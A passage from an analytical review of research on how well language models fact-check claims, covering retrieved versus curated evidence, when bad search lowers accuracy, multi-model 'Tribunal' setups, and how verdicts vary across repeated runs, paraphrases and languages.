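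GPT-4o included at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to PolitiFact's article about the exact claim. Other fact-checkers, such as Snopes and FactCheck.org, were also among its most common sources. The gain of 0.50 therefore can't be credited to independent evidence.

The numbers do allow a rough check on the remaining answers. GPT-4o with search was right about 77% of all the claims. Suppose it was right every time it linked to PolitiFact's article. It must then have been right about the rest this often:

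(77 − 46) / (100 − 46) = 57%

That is still twice its 27% accuracy from memory. Either GPT-4o made good use of other sources, or it read fact-checks without linking to them. Separate accuracy figures for answers with and without the link would help show which happened, but DeVerna and colleagues don't report them.

Most models scored between 0.80 and 0.91 when given curated summaries, and their scores changed little whether they received three, six or nine. The right summary was among the top three for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%.

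### What the 233% gain means

DeVerna and colleagues report that curated summaries improved macro F1 by 233% on average. This is a relative change, which divides the gain by the starting score:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

A model that goes from 0.15 to 0.50 has gained 233%. So has one that goes from 0.27 to 0.90.

Such percentages are possible because the starting scores were low. Macro F1 can't go above 1, so GPT-4o with web search, which started at 0.76, could have gained at most 32%, and it gained 21%. Llama 3.2 11B with nine summaries had the largest relative gain in the study, 351%, but it rose from 0.15 to only 0.66. Someone choosing by relative gain would pick the Llama model over GPT-4o with search and summaries, which scored 0.92.

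The average also gives some models more weight than others. The nine standard models account for 27 of its 35 comparisons because each appears with three, six and nine summaries. If each set-up counts once, with six summaries, the average relative gain is about 211%. The average absolute gain is 0.53, which is easier to interpret and still very large.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's own summary of the study, states that "accuracy" improved by 233%, but that figure is for macro F1. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

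### Is access to information the real limit?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by a lack of the right information, not by how they reason about it. This is largely right for models working from memory, since the same models did far better when given the summaries.

The experiment hardly tested reasoning, though, so it doesn't show that reasoning is good enough. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy its label. With nine summaries, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86% and its average precision was 0.97, which implies that only about 3% of the claims got a wrong label. It must have answered "not enough information" for most of the other claims it missed, although the right summary was almost always among the nine.

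Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored 0.38 with the same summaries as the others, even though the task required only copying from them. Its errors clearly had causes other than a lack of information.

A fairer test would give models the same articles without the verdicts. Shukla and colleagues came close to this with their edited PolitiFact articles. They used 2,982 claims, split almost evenly between five labels, so random guessing would have a macro F1 of about 0.20. Three small models read each article and chose a label directly, without RAV's questions:

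| Model | Full article | Verdict cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The annotators had removed only about 18% of the text, but two of the three models fell to the level of guessing. Some of the deleted sentences explained how the facts fit together, so the models lost more than the bare verdict. Still, the facts themselves were mostly there, and people seem to have been able to use them. On a sample of 200 claims, the three annotators' labels and PolitiFact's had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. (The annotators may have remembered some verdicts from the articles they edited, which would make this figure too high.)

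Larger models' scores drop less on the edited articles. With RAV, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.45 on the full articles and 0.38 on the edited ones. The drop is small partly because RAV made poor use of the verdicts in the full articles, since Gemma 2 9B scored 0.59 just by reading those articles.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) ran a similar test with European fact-checks as evidence, using GPT-4o mini to remove the sentences that gave away the verdict. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%. These scores only count how often a model answered "refuted", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%, and the results don't show that either model could tell true claims from false ones. The comparison between languages is more informative, because on Romanian claims, with the same kind of evidence,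 Llama scored only 18% and Qwen 34%. Both models handle Romanian poorly, so they couldn't make good use of the evidence they were given.

ClaimCheck provides the most direct evidence about reasoning. Putta and colleagues tested it on the same 100 claims with and without letting its model, Qwen3-4B, write out its reasoning before answering. ClaimCheck got 75% right with reasoning on throughout and 54% with it off, below the 61% for always answering "refuted". Turning reasoning off only for the final verdict, after the evidence had been gathered, lowered accuracy by 10 points. With only 100 claims, the 10-point drop could be due to chance, but the 21-point drop is too large for that.

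The larger Qwen3-32B scored 76% on the 100 claims, only one point more than the 4B version. That fits DeVerna and colleagues' view that more capable models aren't the solution, but it could also mean that both systems were close to the highest score that AVeriTeC's labels allow.

Accuracy also depends on how well a model applies the dataset's labels. In the May version of ClaimCheck, Putta and colleagues kept the search stage the same and changed only the model that gave the verdict. The standard Qwen2.5-7B got 28.0% right, because it tended to answer "not enough information" even when the evidence was sufficient. After training on AVeriTeC's labelled examples, the same model got 62.6%. GPT-4o, without this training, got 39.6%. The training added no facts about the claims being tested, so most of the improvement must have come from learning how AVeriTeC's annotators choose labels.

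DeVerna and colleagues' study doesn't measure how much PolitiFact's evidence alone improves accuracy, because the summaries given to the models included the verdicts. It shows that current models can reliably match a claim to a published fact-check and report the result. The smaller studies suggest that models would score well below 0.90 with PolitiFact's evidence but no verdict.

### When the same claims come back

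Matching claims to published fact-checks is still useful if the claims recur, because copying a professional's verdict is better than having a model guess. It can also be cheap, since GPT-4o mini, the less expensive model, scored 0.89 with six summaries, almost the same as GPT-4o. The user can also read the original article, which makes a mistake easier to spot than in a verdict a model assembled from ten web pages.

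How much this helps depends on the share of incoming claims that somebody has already checked. In DeVerna and colleagues' test the share was close to 100%, since they built the collection from the same archive as the claims. In Putta and colleagues' May test, which allowed only fact-checks older than the claim, it was 15.8%. A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose GPT-4o gets 86% right when there is a matching summary and 27%, its score from memory, when there isn't:

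0.158 × 86% + 0.842 × 27% = 36%

Accuracy would then rise from 27% to 36%, compared with 86% in the study. This estimate combines results from two different test sets, and a chatbot's users may ask about old rumours more often than fact-checkers write about them, so the true figure for a given service could be much higher.

Matching would probably also be less reliable in practice. DeVerna and colleagues searched their collection with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim and the speaker's name. Rumours usually recur with different wording, a different speaker and sometimes a new number or date.

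The system also needs to detect when no summary matches the claim. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant, but they often gave a verdict anyway. The software itself could instead decline to answer whenever no summary is similar enough to the claim, but the study didn't try this.

The May version of ClaimCheck looked for an existing fact-check first and searched the open web only if it found none. Its overall accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 59.8% when it used open search for every claim. It was correct on 75.9% of the claims for which it found a fact-check. If looking for one first didn't change its accuracy on the other claims, open search alone would have been correct on about 58% of these, so using existing fact-checks raised accuracy on them by about 18 percentage points.

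## When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

Search sometimes lowers accuracy. GPT-4 got fewer "mostly false" claims right when it could search, and Google's Gemini models scored slightly worse with web search. Usmanova and colleagues kept the model and the prompt the same, changed only the evidence, and found far bigger drops in accuracy, in one case more than 40 points.

### Keyword search on four datasets

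One study compared nine systems on the AVeriTeC, ClimateCheck, SciFact and ClimateFEVER datasets. SciFact has 1,409 biomedical claims written by experts, with 5,183 research abstracts as evidence. ClimateFEVER has 7,675 real-world claims about the climate, with evidence from Wikipedia.

Five of the systems received only the claim: a random guesser, two simple classifiers based on which words a claim contains, and two small language models trained on each dataset's labels. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged every claim twice, once from the claim alone and once with documents retrieved by BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The last two systems, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, placed first and second in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC and used their own retrieval.

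The table gives accuracy in percent, with one of the word classifiers for comparison:

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, claim only | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 8B, claim only | 31.0 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 8B, retrieved evidence | 52.6 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 70B, claim only | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B, retrieved evidence | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
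| SANCTUARY | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

Retrieved evidence raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 6.8 points on AVeriTeC and cut it by 19.4 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, the word classifier beat every system that read evidence by at least 20 points.

The BM25 search mostly failed on these claims, which are full of slang and hashtags that scientific abstracts don't use. Its top five results contained only about 6% of the relevant documents. For a post about disappearing ice caps that began with "LOL", it returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature.

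The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on about 2,560 labelled ClimateCheck claims and could learn which wording usually went with which label, while the two competition systems had been built for other data. AIC CTU's search index also worked poorly on a collection of nearly 400,000 abstracts. The classifier's win shows that ClimateCheck's labels are easy to predict from wording, but not that it can check facts.

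Even when retrieval raises scores, the evidence may not be the reason. On AVeriTeC, BM25 found only about 12% of the documents that annotators had cited, so Llama 8B's 21.6-point gain is hard to explain. Other pages may have been useful, or having documents in the prompt may have changed how often the model chose each label. The second effect seems to have occurred on ClimateFEVER, where Llama 70B had labelled more than 85% of claims "refutes" before retrieval, although that label was correct for fewer than 20%. Almost any change that made it choose "refutes" less often would have raised its score.

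The ClimateCheck figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 70B with evidence, the main results give a macro F1 of 0.32, but the per-label F1 scores in the paper's appendix average 0.50. The model scored 0.45 from the claim alone, so if the appendix is right, evidence slightly improved its macro F1. The harm to Llama 70B is therefore less certain than the 19.4-point drop suggests. On either set of numbers, Llama 8B does worse with evidence and SANCTUARY scores below the word classifier.

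Usmanova and colleagues then replaced the retrieved documents with gold evidence, which raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This is convincing for SciFact, where SANCTUARY's retriever found 65% of the annotated evidence in its top five results, compared with 21% for BM25, and SANCTUARY was 23 points more accurate than Llama 70B. It is less convincing for ClimateCheck, because even with the 14 or 15 points that gold evidence added, Llama 8B would reach about 42% and Llama 70B about 50%, both below their claim-only scores.

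Some of the apparent errors may not be real errors. Two Claude models reviewed a sample of 40 errors from across the datasets, and each classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from gaps of less than about five points.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with a keyword retriever

The largest loss came from a much stronger model. In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims, using an identical prompt with no evidence, with three passages from a basic keyword retriever, and with gold evidence. They also tried a search agent. The percentages convert to these numbers of correct verdicts:

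| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Keyword retriever | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Search agent | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

These samples are small, so the model's accuracy on a larger set of AVeriTeC claims could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 50% with the keyword retriever and from 77% to 93% with gold evidence.

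The loss of 27 correct verdicts on AVeriTeC is far too big to be chance, no matter how the correct answers in the two conditions overlap. The gain of four from gold evidence and the loss of five on ClimateCheck could each easily be chance. So the test shows clearly that bad documents hurt Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, but not that good ones helped it.

Better documents would have prevented the loss, but so would ignoring the bad ones, since Opus 4.8 got 81% right with no documents. At least 27 of its errors came from how it used poor evidence, or from how the prompt told it to use that evidence. Usmanova and colleagues are therefore only partly right that retrieval must be the bottleneck. They rule out the model's reasoning as the cause of the gap because the model was the same throughout.

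The 38.1% is also weak evidence of how well Opus 4.8 would do with an ordinary search engine. ClaimCheck, which searched the live web, reached 76.4% on AVeriTeC with a far smaller model.

The search agent was meant to handle poor results by searching again. After reading the first passages, Opus 4.8 could either give a verdict or ask for another search, in which case it received eight passages and judged the claim again. It asked for a second search on 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the 55 ClimateCheck claims. Compared with the single search, the agent got six more verdicts right on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck.

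The agent's final verdict was wrong on 33 AVeriTeC claims. It had searched again for only 16 claims, so at least 17 of the wrong verdicts came after a single round of search. The model often failed to detect that its evidence was inadequate, which an agent must do if it decides when to stop searching.

### How bad evidence changes a verdict

Irrelevant passages tend to push a model towards "not enough information". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They took 300 AVeriTeC claims and gave open models only passages that annotators had written for other claims on similar topics. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B answered "not enough information" for 257 of the claims, and the 27B version for 279.

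Only 45 of the 300 claims had that label. Even if the 9B model got all 45 right, it was right on at most 72 claims (24%), compared with 186 (62%) when it had the annotators' evidence.

Opus 4.8 was following its prompt, though, which told it to use only the supplied evidence and not to "fill gaps with memorized world knowledge". Usmanova and colleagues' published Llama prompts similarly define "supports" and "refutes" by what the evidence directly confirms or contradicts. If the Opus prompt used the same definitions, some of the 27 lost verdicts may have been correct judgments about whether the evidence settled the claim, which the test marked wrong because it scored whether the claim was true. A count of the labels Opus 4.8 gave would show how many, but the paper reports only overall scores.

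This might also explain why similar documents helped Llama 70B on AVeriTeC and hurt a much better model. The models in the main comparison overused "refuted" on that dataset, where it is the right label for 61% of claims. When the search fails, a model that defaults to the most common label loses much less accuracy than one that reports a lack of evidence.

Retrieved passages that are on topic but don't settle the claim can make verdicts less accurate. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had Qwen 3.5 9B check 193 claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0. The model first searched two collections of about 50 annotated passages each. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead, split into 20.8 million passages, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0.

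The model did worse on the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", getting 49 right with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. On the other 128 claims, it got 101 right both times. The small collections had nothing on the subject of most of the 65 claims, so it was easy to see that the evidence was missing. Wikipedia always had something on the subject, and the model usually treated it as decisive, giving a definite verdict in 48 of its 51 errors. A few of those verdicts may have been right, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

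Models also tend to follow false evidence. Shah altered details in the sentences most relevant to each claim, so the evidence looked useful but was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 22% at the milder of two settings, and to 17% at the stronger one. Deleting relevant sentences at the milder setting lowered it to 56%. Adding unrelated sentences in place of the original ones did much less harm. In German, replacing 40% of the sentences this way lowered accuracy only from 71% to 67%.

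Shah's scores count only "refuted" answers, so the fall shows that altered evidence made the model refute fewer false claims. The scores don't show how often it called those claims true, because some of its other answers may have been "not enough information".

The small effect of filler fits what Niwa and colleagues found with newer models. They put the passage that settled each claim among extracts from up to ten web pages. Compared with answering from memory, this raised macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.60 to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5. Irrelevant text seems to be a much smaller problem when the right passage is also present, at least for strong models. One of the smaller Japanese models scored 0.69 when it saw only the deciding passage but 0.46 when it had to find that passage among the pages, barely above its 0.44 from memory. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking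 Effectiveness* (2026) varied the length of the prompt and the position of the relevant evidence, and found that the arrangement of the text can matter too.

It is harder to show that instructions to rely on the evidence suppress correct memories. A direct test would give a model the same bad documents with and without the instruction, and none of these studies did that. The Opus 4.8 test comes closest. The model lost correct verdicts when it was given documents, but the test can't distinguish whether it was following the instruction or was misled by the documents.

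Some evidence suggests that retrieval doesn't always suppress memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models' verdicts often stay the same after the supporting evidence is removed. The paper treats this as a fault and proposes a training method to make verdicts depend on the evidence. That is reasonable for a fact-checker who needs to trace a verdict to its sources, but a model trained this way might also lose more accuracy when the search fails, because it would be less likely to fall back on memory.

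Software that enforces reliance on evidence can also make verdicts worse. In the Wikipedia study, which also included 100 AVeriTeC claims, Pavlíček and colleagues used rules that changed a verdict to "not enough information" when the model hadn't supported it properly. With the annotators' evidence available, these rules reduced correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65. The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what somebody had said, but it was once applied to a claim about revenue going "to states" because "states" was mistaken for a verb.

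### How good retrieval has to be

A short calculation gives the point at which searching becomes better than relying on memory. Let M be a model's accuracy from memory, G its accuracy with good evidence and B its accuracy with bad evidence. If the search finds good evidence for a share h of the claims, accuracy with retrieval is:

hG + (1 − h)B

Retrieval helps when this is greater than M. Subtracting B from both sides gives h(G − B) > M − B. As long as good evidence is better than bad, this means:

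h > (M − B) / (G − B)

For Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, using the keyword retriever's score as B:

(81.0 − 38.1) / (87.3 − 38.1) = 0.87

The search would have to find good evidence for 87% of claims before it was worth using. If the model got only 53% right from memory, as GPT-4o did on AVeriTeC, and the other two scores stayed the same, the threshold would be 30%. The threshold is higher for a model that is more accurate from memory because a bad search lowers its accuracy more and a good one raises it less.

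At the other extreme, some models score so low from memory that poor evidence can hardly make them worse. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models judging biomedical claims scored 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from the database PubMed, and 0.648 with gold evidence. Since even the poor evidence from PubMed raised their score slightly, the threshold is below zero and any search is worth trying. Trained classifiers in the same study fell from 0.547 to 0.386 with the retrieved abstracts.

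These thresholds are rough because the formula classes all evidence as either good or bad, and classes everything the Opus retriever found as bad. The second simplification makes little difference. The same kind of retriever found about 13% of the annotated documents on AVeriTeC, and if 13% of claims got good evidence, B would be about 31% and the threshold 0.89.

The small sample matters more, because gold evidence beat memory by only four claims. If the true difference were zero, the threshold would be 1 and no search could improve on memory.

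The formula also assumes that a search is equally likely to succeed whether or not the model can judge the claim from memory. But well-documented facts are probably easier both to recall and to find. Searches would then succeed mostly where they were least needed, which would raise the real threshold.

The threshold would be lower for new claims, because the model would have less information about them in memory. Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.6, was 14 points less accurate on the newest VERITAS claims than on the whole set. If Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 81% by as much and its other scores didn't change, the threshold would drop to 0.59.

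Most retrievers in Usmanova and colleagues' comparison would have trouble reaching even the lower thresholds. AIC CTU's retriever had the best result, finding 73% of the annotated evidence in its top five results on SciFact. By the same measure, no system found more than 13% on AVeriTeC or 12% on ClimateCheck. These rates probably understate how often a search finds useful evidence, because they only count documents that annotators cited.

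Besides improving the search, one could raise B by changing the model or its instructions. If a model could recognise useless documents and answer from memory instead, B would equal M and the threshold would be zero. Whether models can be made to do this reliably matters as much as the quality of the search engine.

### Larger models and more roles on fixed evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a larger model, or several models checking each other's work, would handle evidence better. Of their 300 claims, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Most claims came with eight passages, a mix of the annotators' evidence and passages written for other claims. The models couldn't search, so any difference had to come from how they used the passages.

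The simplest method was a single judge, one model that read everything and gave a verdict. Another asked the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The most elaborate was a "Tribunal", which worked like this:

1. An Advocate and a Challenger each proposed findings for or against the claim, backed by quotations.
2. Software checked that every quotation really appeared in the passages.
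3. An Auditor judged what each quotation established, without knowing who had proposed it or what it was supposed to show.
4. Software worked out the verdict from the findings that survived, or declined to give one.

A definite verdict here means any label except "not enough information". The last column shows how often each method still gave one when it had only passages about other claims:

| Method | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts, evidence withheld |
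|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 43 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 21 |
| 9B judge, vote of five | 196 | 212 | – |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 38 |
| 27B Tribunal | 156 | 153 | – |
| 9B Tribunal with 27B Auditor | 153 | 149 | 25 |

The larger 27B judge was right on 30 fewer claims than the 9B judge because it gave far fewer definite verdicts. The definite verdicts it did give were correct more often, at 81% compared with 75%. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the eight-month sentences but left out the names. The 9B judge called the claim supported, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

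Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The 27B judge gave 35 fewer correct definite verdicts than the 9B judge, but also 22 fewer wrong ones. The 27B judge is therefore the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. This calculation leaves out the few extra claims on which the 27B judge correctly reported a lack of evidence.

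The comparison may also have favoured the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts with the 9B version, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off extended reasoning. A larger model with a prompt written for it might do much better.

The 9B Tribunal on its own did worse than the 9B judge because it gave no definite verdict on almost half the claims, and the 27B Tribunal only matched the 27B judge. The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. Using the 9B Tribunal's verdict when it was definite, and the 9B judge's otherwise, got 195 claims right. The vote of five got 196. Both methods processed roughly five times as much text as a single judge. The extra roles therefore improved accuracy no more than asking the same model again, though the Tribunal also produces a list of quotations that a person can check.

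The Tribunal's results depended mostly on the Auditor. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. Using an Auditor from another company didn't make its mistakes more independent. As judges, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the 27B Qwen model made errors that were more alike than those of the two Qwen models.

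When the evidence was withheld, every method should have declined almost every time. The 9B Tribunal still gave 38 verdicts, not clearly fewer than the 9B judge's 43. With the 27B Auditor it gave 25, and the 27B judge alone gave 21. But the larger model also declined more often when the evidence was good, so it seems to have been more likely to decline in general rather than better at telling good evidence from bad.

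The 9B judge matched the official label on 27 of the 43 verdicts it gave without proper evidence. It may have reached some of these correct verdicts because it remembered the answer or because a passage about another claim happened to be relevant, but others were plainly accidents. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages retrieved for it identified the source of a different story as a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted that sentence as evidence against the vegan claim, the 9B Auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. The quotation check passed because the sentence was in the passage.

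## How much verdicts vary across repeats, wordings and similar claims

Most of the accuracy scores so far come from asking a model about each claim once. Someone who asks a chatbot once whether Congress gave itself a pay raise can't tell whether the answer would have been different an hour later, with different wording or in another language.

### Five kinds of variation

A verdict can change when somebody repeats the same prompt, rewords the claim, swaps in a very similar claim, translates it, or asks again after weeks have passed or the company has updated the model. Each kind of variation needs its own measure:

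| What changes | Measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | Verdict consistency: the share of claims that get the same verdict in every run |
| The wording | Mismatch rate: the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all wordings |
| The claim, to a very similar one | Pair agreement: the share of matched pairs, both with the same correct verdict, that get the same verdict from the model |
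| The language | Loss from English: of the claims a model gets right in English, the share it gets wrong in another language |
| The date or model version | Change rate: the share of claims whose verdict differs between two dates or versions |

If a model's verdicts vary between identical runs, they will also vary between paraphrases, languages and dates. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to switch off the randomness in the model's output or test each wording several times.

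A good result on these measures doesn't mean a model is accurate, because a program that answers "false" to every claim would also never change its verdict.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal consistency

Suppose a model has two verdicts to choose from and a probability p of getting a given claim right. Two independent runs agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a model has a 75% chance of judging each true-or-false claim correctly, two independent runs will give the same verdict on a claim 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that is always right about 75 of 100 claims and always wrong about the other 25 has the same accuracy, but it gives the same verdicts on every run.

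Most models will fall somewhere in between. If a is the accuracy and v is the variance of p across claims, the average agreement is:

agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a) + 2v

The first model has a variance of 0, and the second has a variance of 0.1875, the largest possible at 75% accuracy. An accuracy score doesn't measure variance, so it can't distinguish between the two models.

Asking the first model five times and taking the majority verdict would raise its accuracy to about 90%. The second model's accuracy would stay at 75% no matter how many times it was asked, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

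Verdict consistency also depends on the number of runs, so a consistency score is hard to interpret unless that number is reported. The first model would give the same verdict in all three runs on 44% of claims, but in all ten runs on only 6%.

Similarly, comparing accuracy on two dates doesn't show how many individual results changed. In Pelrine and colleagues' test on LIAR, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 56.0% between two releases of GPT-4, so the model must have gone from right to wrong on at least 10.5% of the claims. But the scores would be the same if it had gone from right to wrong on 44% and from wrong to right on 33.5%, a change on 77.5% of the claims.

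### PolitiFact's newsroom test in 2023

PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 fact-checks, using a free account and asking two questions about each claim. ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's rating in half the cases. In the rest, it made a mistake, refused to answer or reached a different conclusion. Its answers changed with the phrasing and order of the questions, and repeating a question sometimes produced two different ratings. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, called ChatGPT "wildly inconsistent".

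Two of the claims were invented quotations. In one, Kamala Harris called American churches propaganda centres. In the other, Marjorie Taylor Greene said that the Bible was written in English because Jesus loves the United States most. PolitiFact had rated both "False" because nothing showed that either woman had said it. ChatGPT found no record of either quotation but called the Harris one "categorically" false and refused to rate the Greene one.

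The knowledge cutoff doesn't explain the difference, since PolitiFact had published both fact-checks before ChatGPT's cutoff of September 2021. Either political bias or chance could explain it. If a model has a 75% probability of giving the right verdict on each of two claims, it will get exactly one of them right 37.5% of the time, even with no bias. PolitiFact would have needed to ask about each quotation many times, or test many pairs of claims, to show that the names made the difference.

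ChatGPT's verdict on another of the 40 claims may have depended on one word. The claim was that George Washington mandated smallpox vaccinations for his troops, which PolitiFact had rated "Mostly true". Washington had ordered inoculation by an older method, but ChatGPT answered "False" because smallpox vaccines didn't exist yet. If the claim had said "inoculations", ChatGPT might well have given a different verdict, and that would arguably have been correct.

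This was a newsroom experiment with an early chatbot, and the article doesn't report how often its answers changed. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times* reports that ChatGPT's answers also kept changing in later tests. According to Mesut Cicek, one of the researchers, other AI systems had comparable results in similar tests.

The best current models are much steadier on simple questions, but their answers still vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a best score of 92.4% for getting questions right every time. These are general questions,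 many of them about images, and fact-checked claims are usually harder.

### Stability under paraphrase

The most detailed recent measurements of how paraphrasing affects answers also use general questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 mini write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Two automatic checks then removed paraphrases that seemed to ask something different. They also switched off random sampling, so that changes in the answers would come from the wording.

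TruthfulQA, one of the factual sets, is the closest to fact-checking because its questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for five of the models. Its last column gives the share of questions on which at least two wordings led to different grades, out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted":

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority of wordings | Mismatch rate | Any disagreement |
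|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 16.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-4o's grade changed on about one question in six, but its accuracy moved by only 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model here, had a mismatch rate of 23.1% and exactly the same accuracy both ways.

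Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models generally gave more consistent verdicts, and so did models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so current models may do better.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that both had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five paraphrases, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty version. Not every faulty version would change the grade, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions the same. But faulty paraphrases can affect the last column of the table more than the mismatch rate, because one is enough to create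 a disagreement.

They also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one wording, and treated the result as an estimate of the information the model has stored but can't reliably retrieve. This makes some sense for open questions, where a lucky guess is rare. It wouldn't work for true-or-false verdicts, because a model that guessed at random on each of five wordings would be right at least once on 97% of claims.

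The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model paraphrase the question before answering. On SimpleQA, the other set of factual questions, this raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3%, but it also raised its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from the model attempting questions it would otherwise have declined, which usually does more harm than good in fact-checking.

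Stability is some evidence that an answer is right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared several ways of predicting which answers were correct, again on general benchmarks. One was to put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question, such as a remark that artists can release records in any year, and see whether the answers changed. This method had an ROC-AUC of 82 on SimpleQA, averaged over 16 models. Agreement between repeated runs scored 79 and agreement between paraphrases 77, while the models' stated confidence scored 49, no better than guessing. But models can also repeat the same mistake consistently, and none of the methods scored above 60 on a set of high-school statistics questions.

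*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to fact-checking. Eleven open models judged each claim ten times, deciding whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported it. The researchers had a language model reword the claims, for example to fix the grammar or make the tone more cautious. In other tests, they inserted one word.

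Most of the models had no significant drop in accuracy, but cautious wording made all 11 more likely to answer that the evidence supported the claim. The increase was 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and 2 to 9 points when it didn't. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately", raised the rate of these answers by 1 to 4 points when the evidence refuted the claim.

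Part of this may be reasonable, because more evidence is compatible with "about 46.6%" than with "46.6%", and annotators found that only 82% of a sample of rewrites kept the original meaning. But if hedging has the same effect on political claims, a speaker could slightly improve a model's verdict on a wrong number by adding "roughly".

### The same claim in other languages

Quelle and Bovet ran an early test of GPT-3.5 on fact-checks in 14 languages, with and without Google search. They converted the fact-checkers' verdicts to a four-point scale and sampled up to 500 claims per language. For the 13 languages other than English, the model judged every claim in the original language and in an automatic English translation. The table gives accuracy for eight of them:

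| Language | Original, memory | English, memory | Original, search | English, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 85% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| French | 82% | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| Turkish | 82% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Portuguese | 66% | 77% | 89% | 87% |
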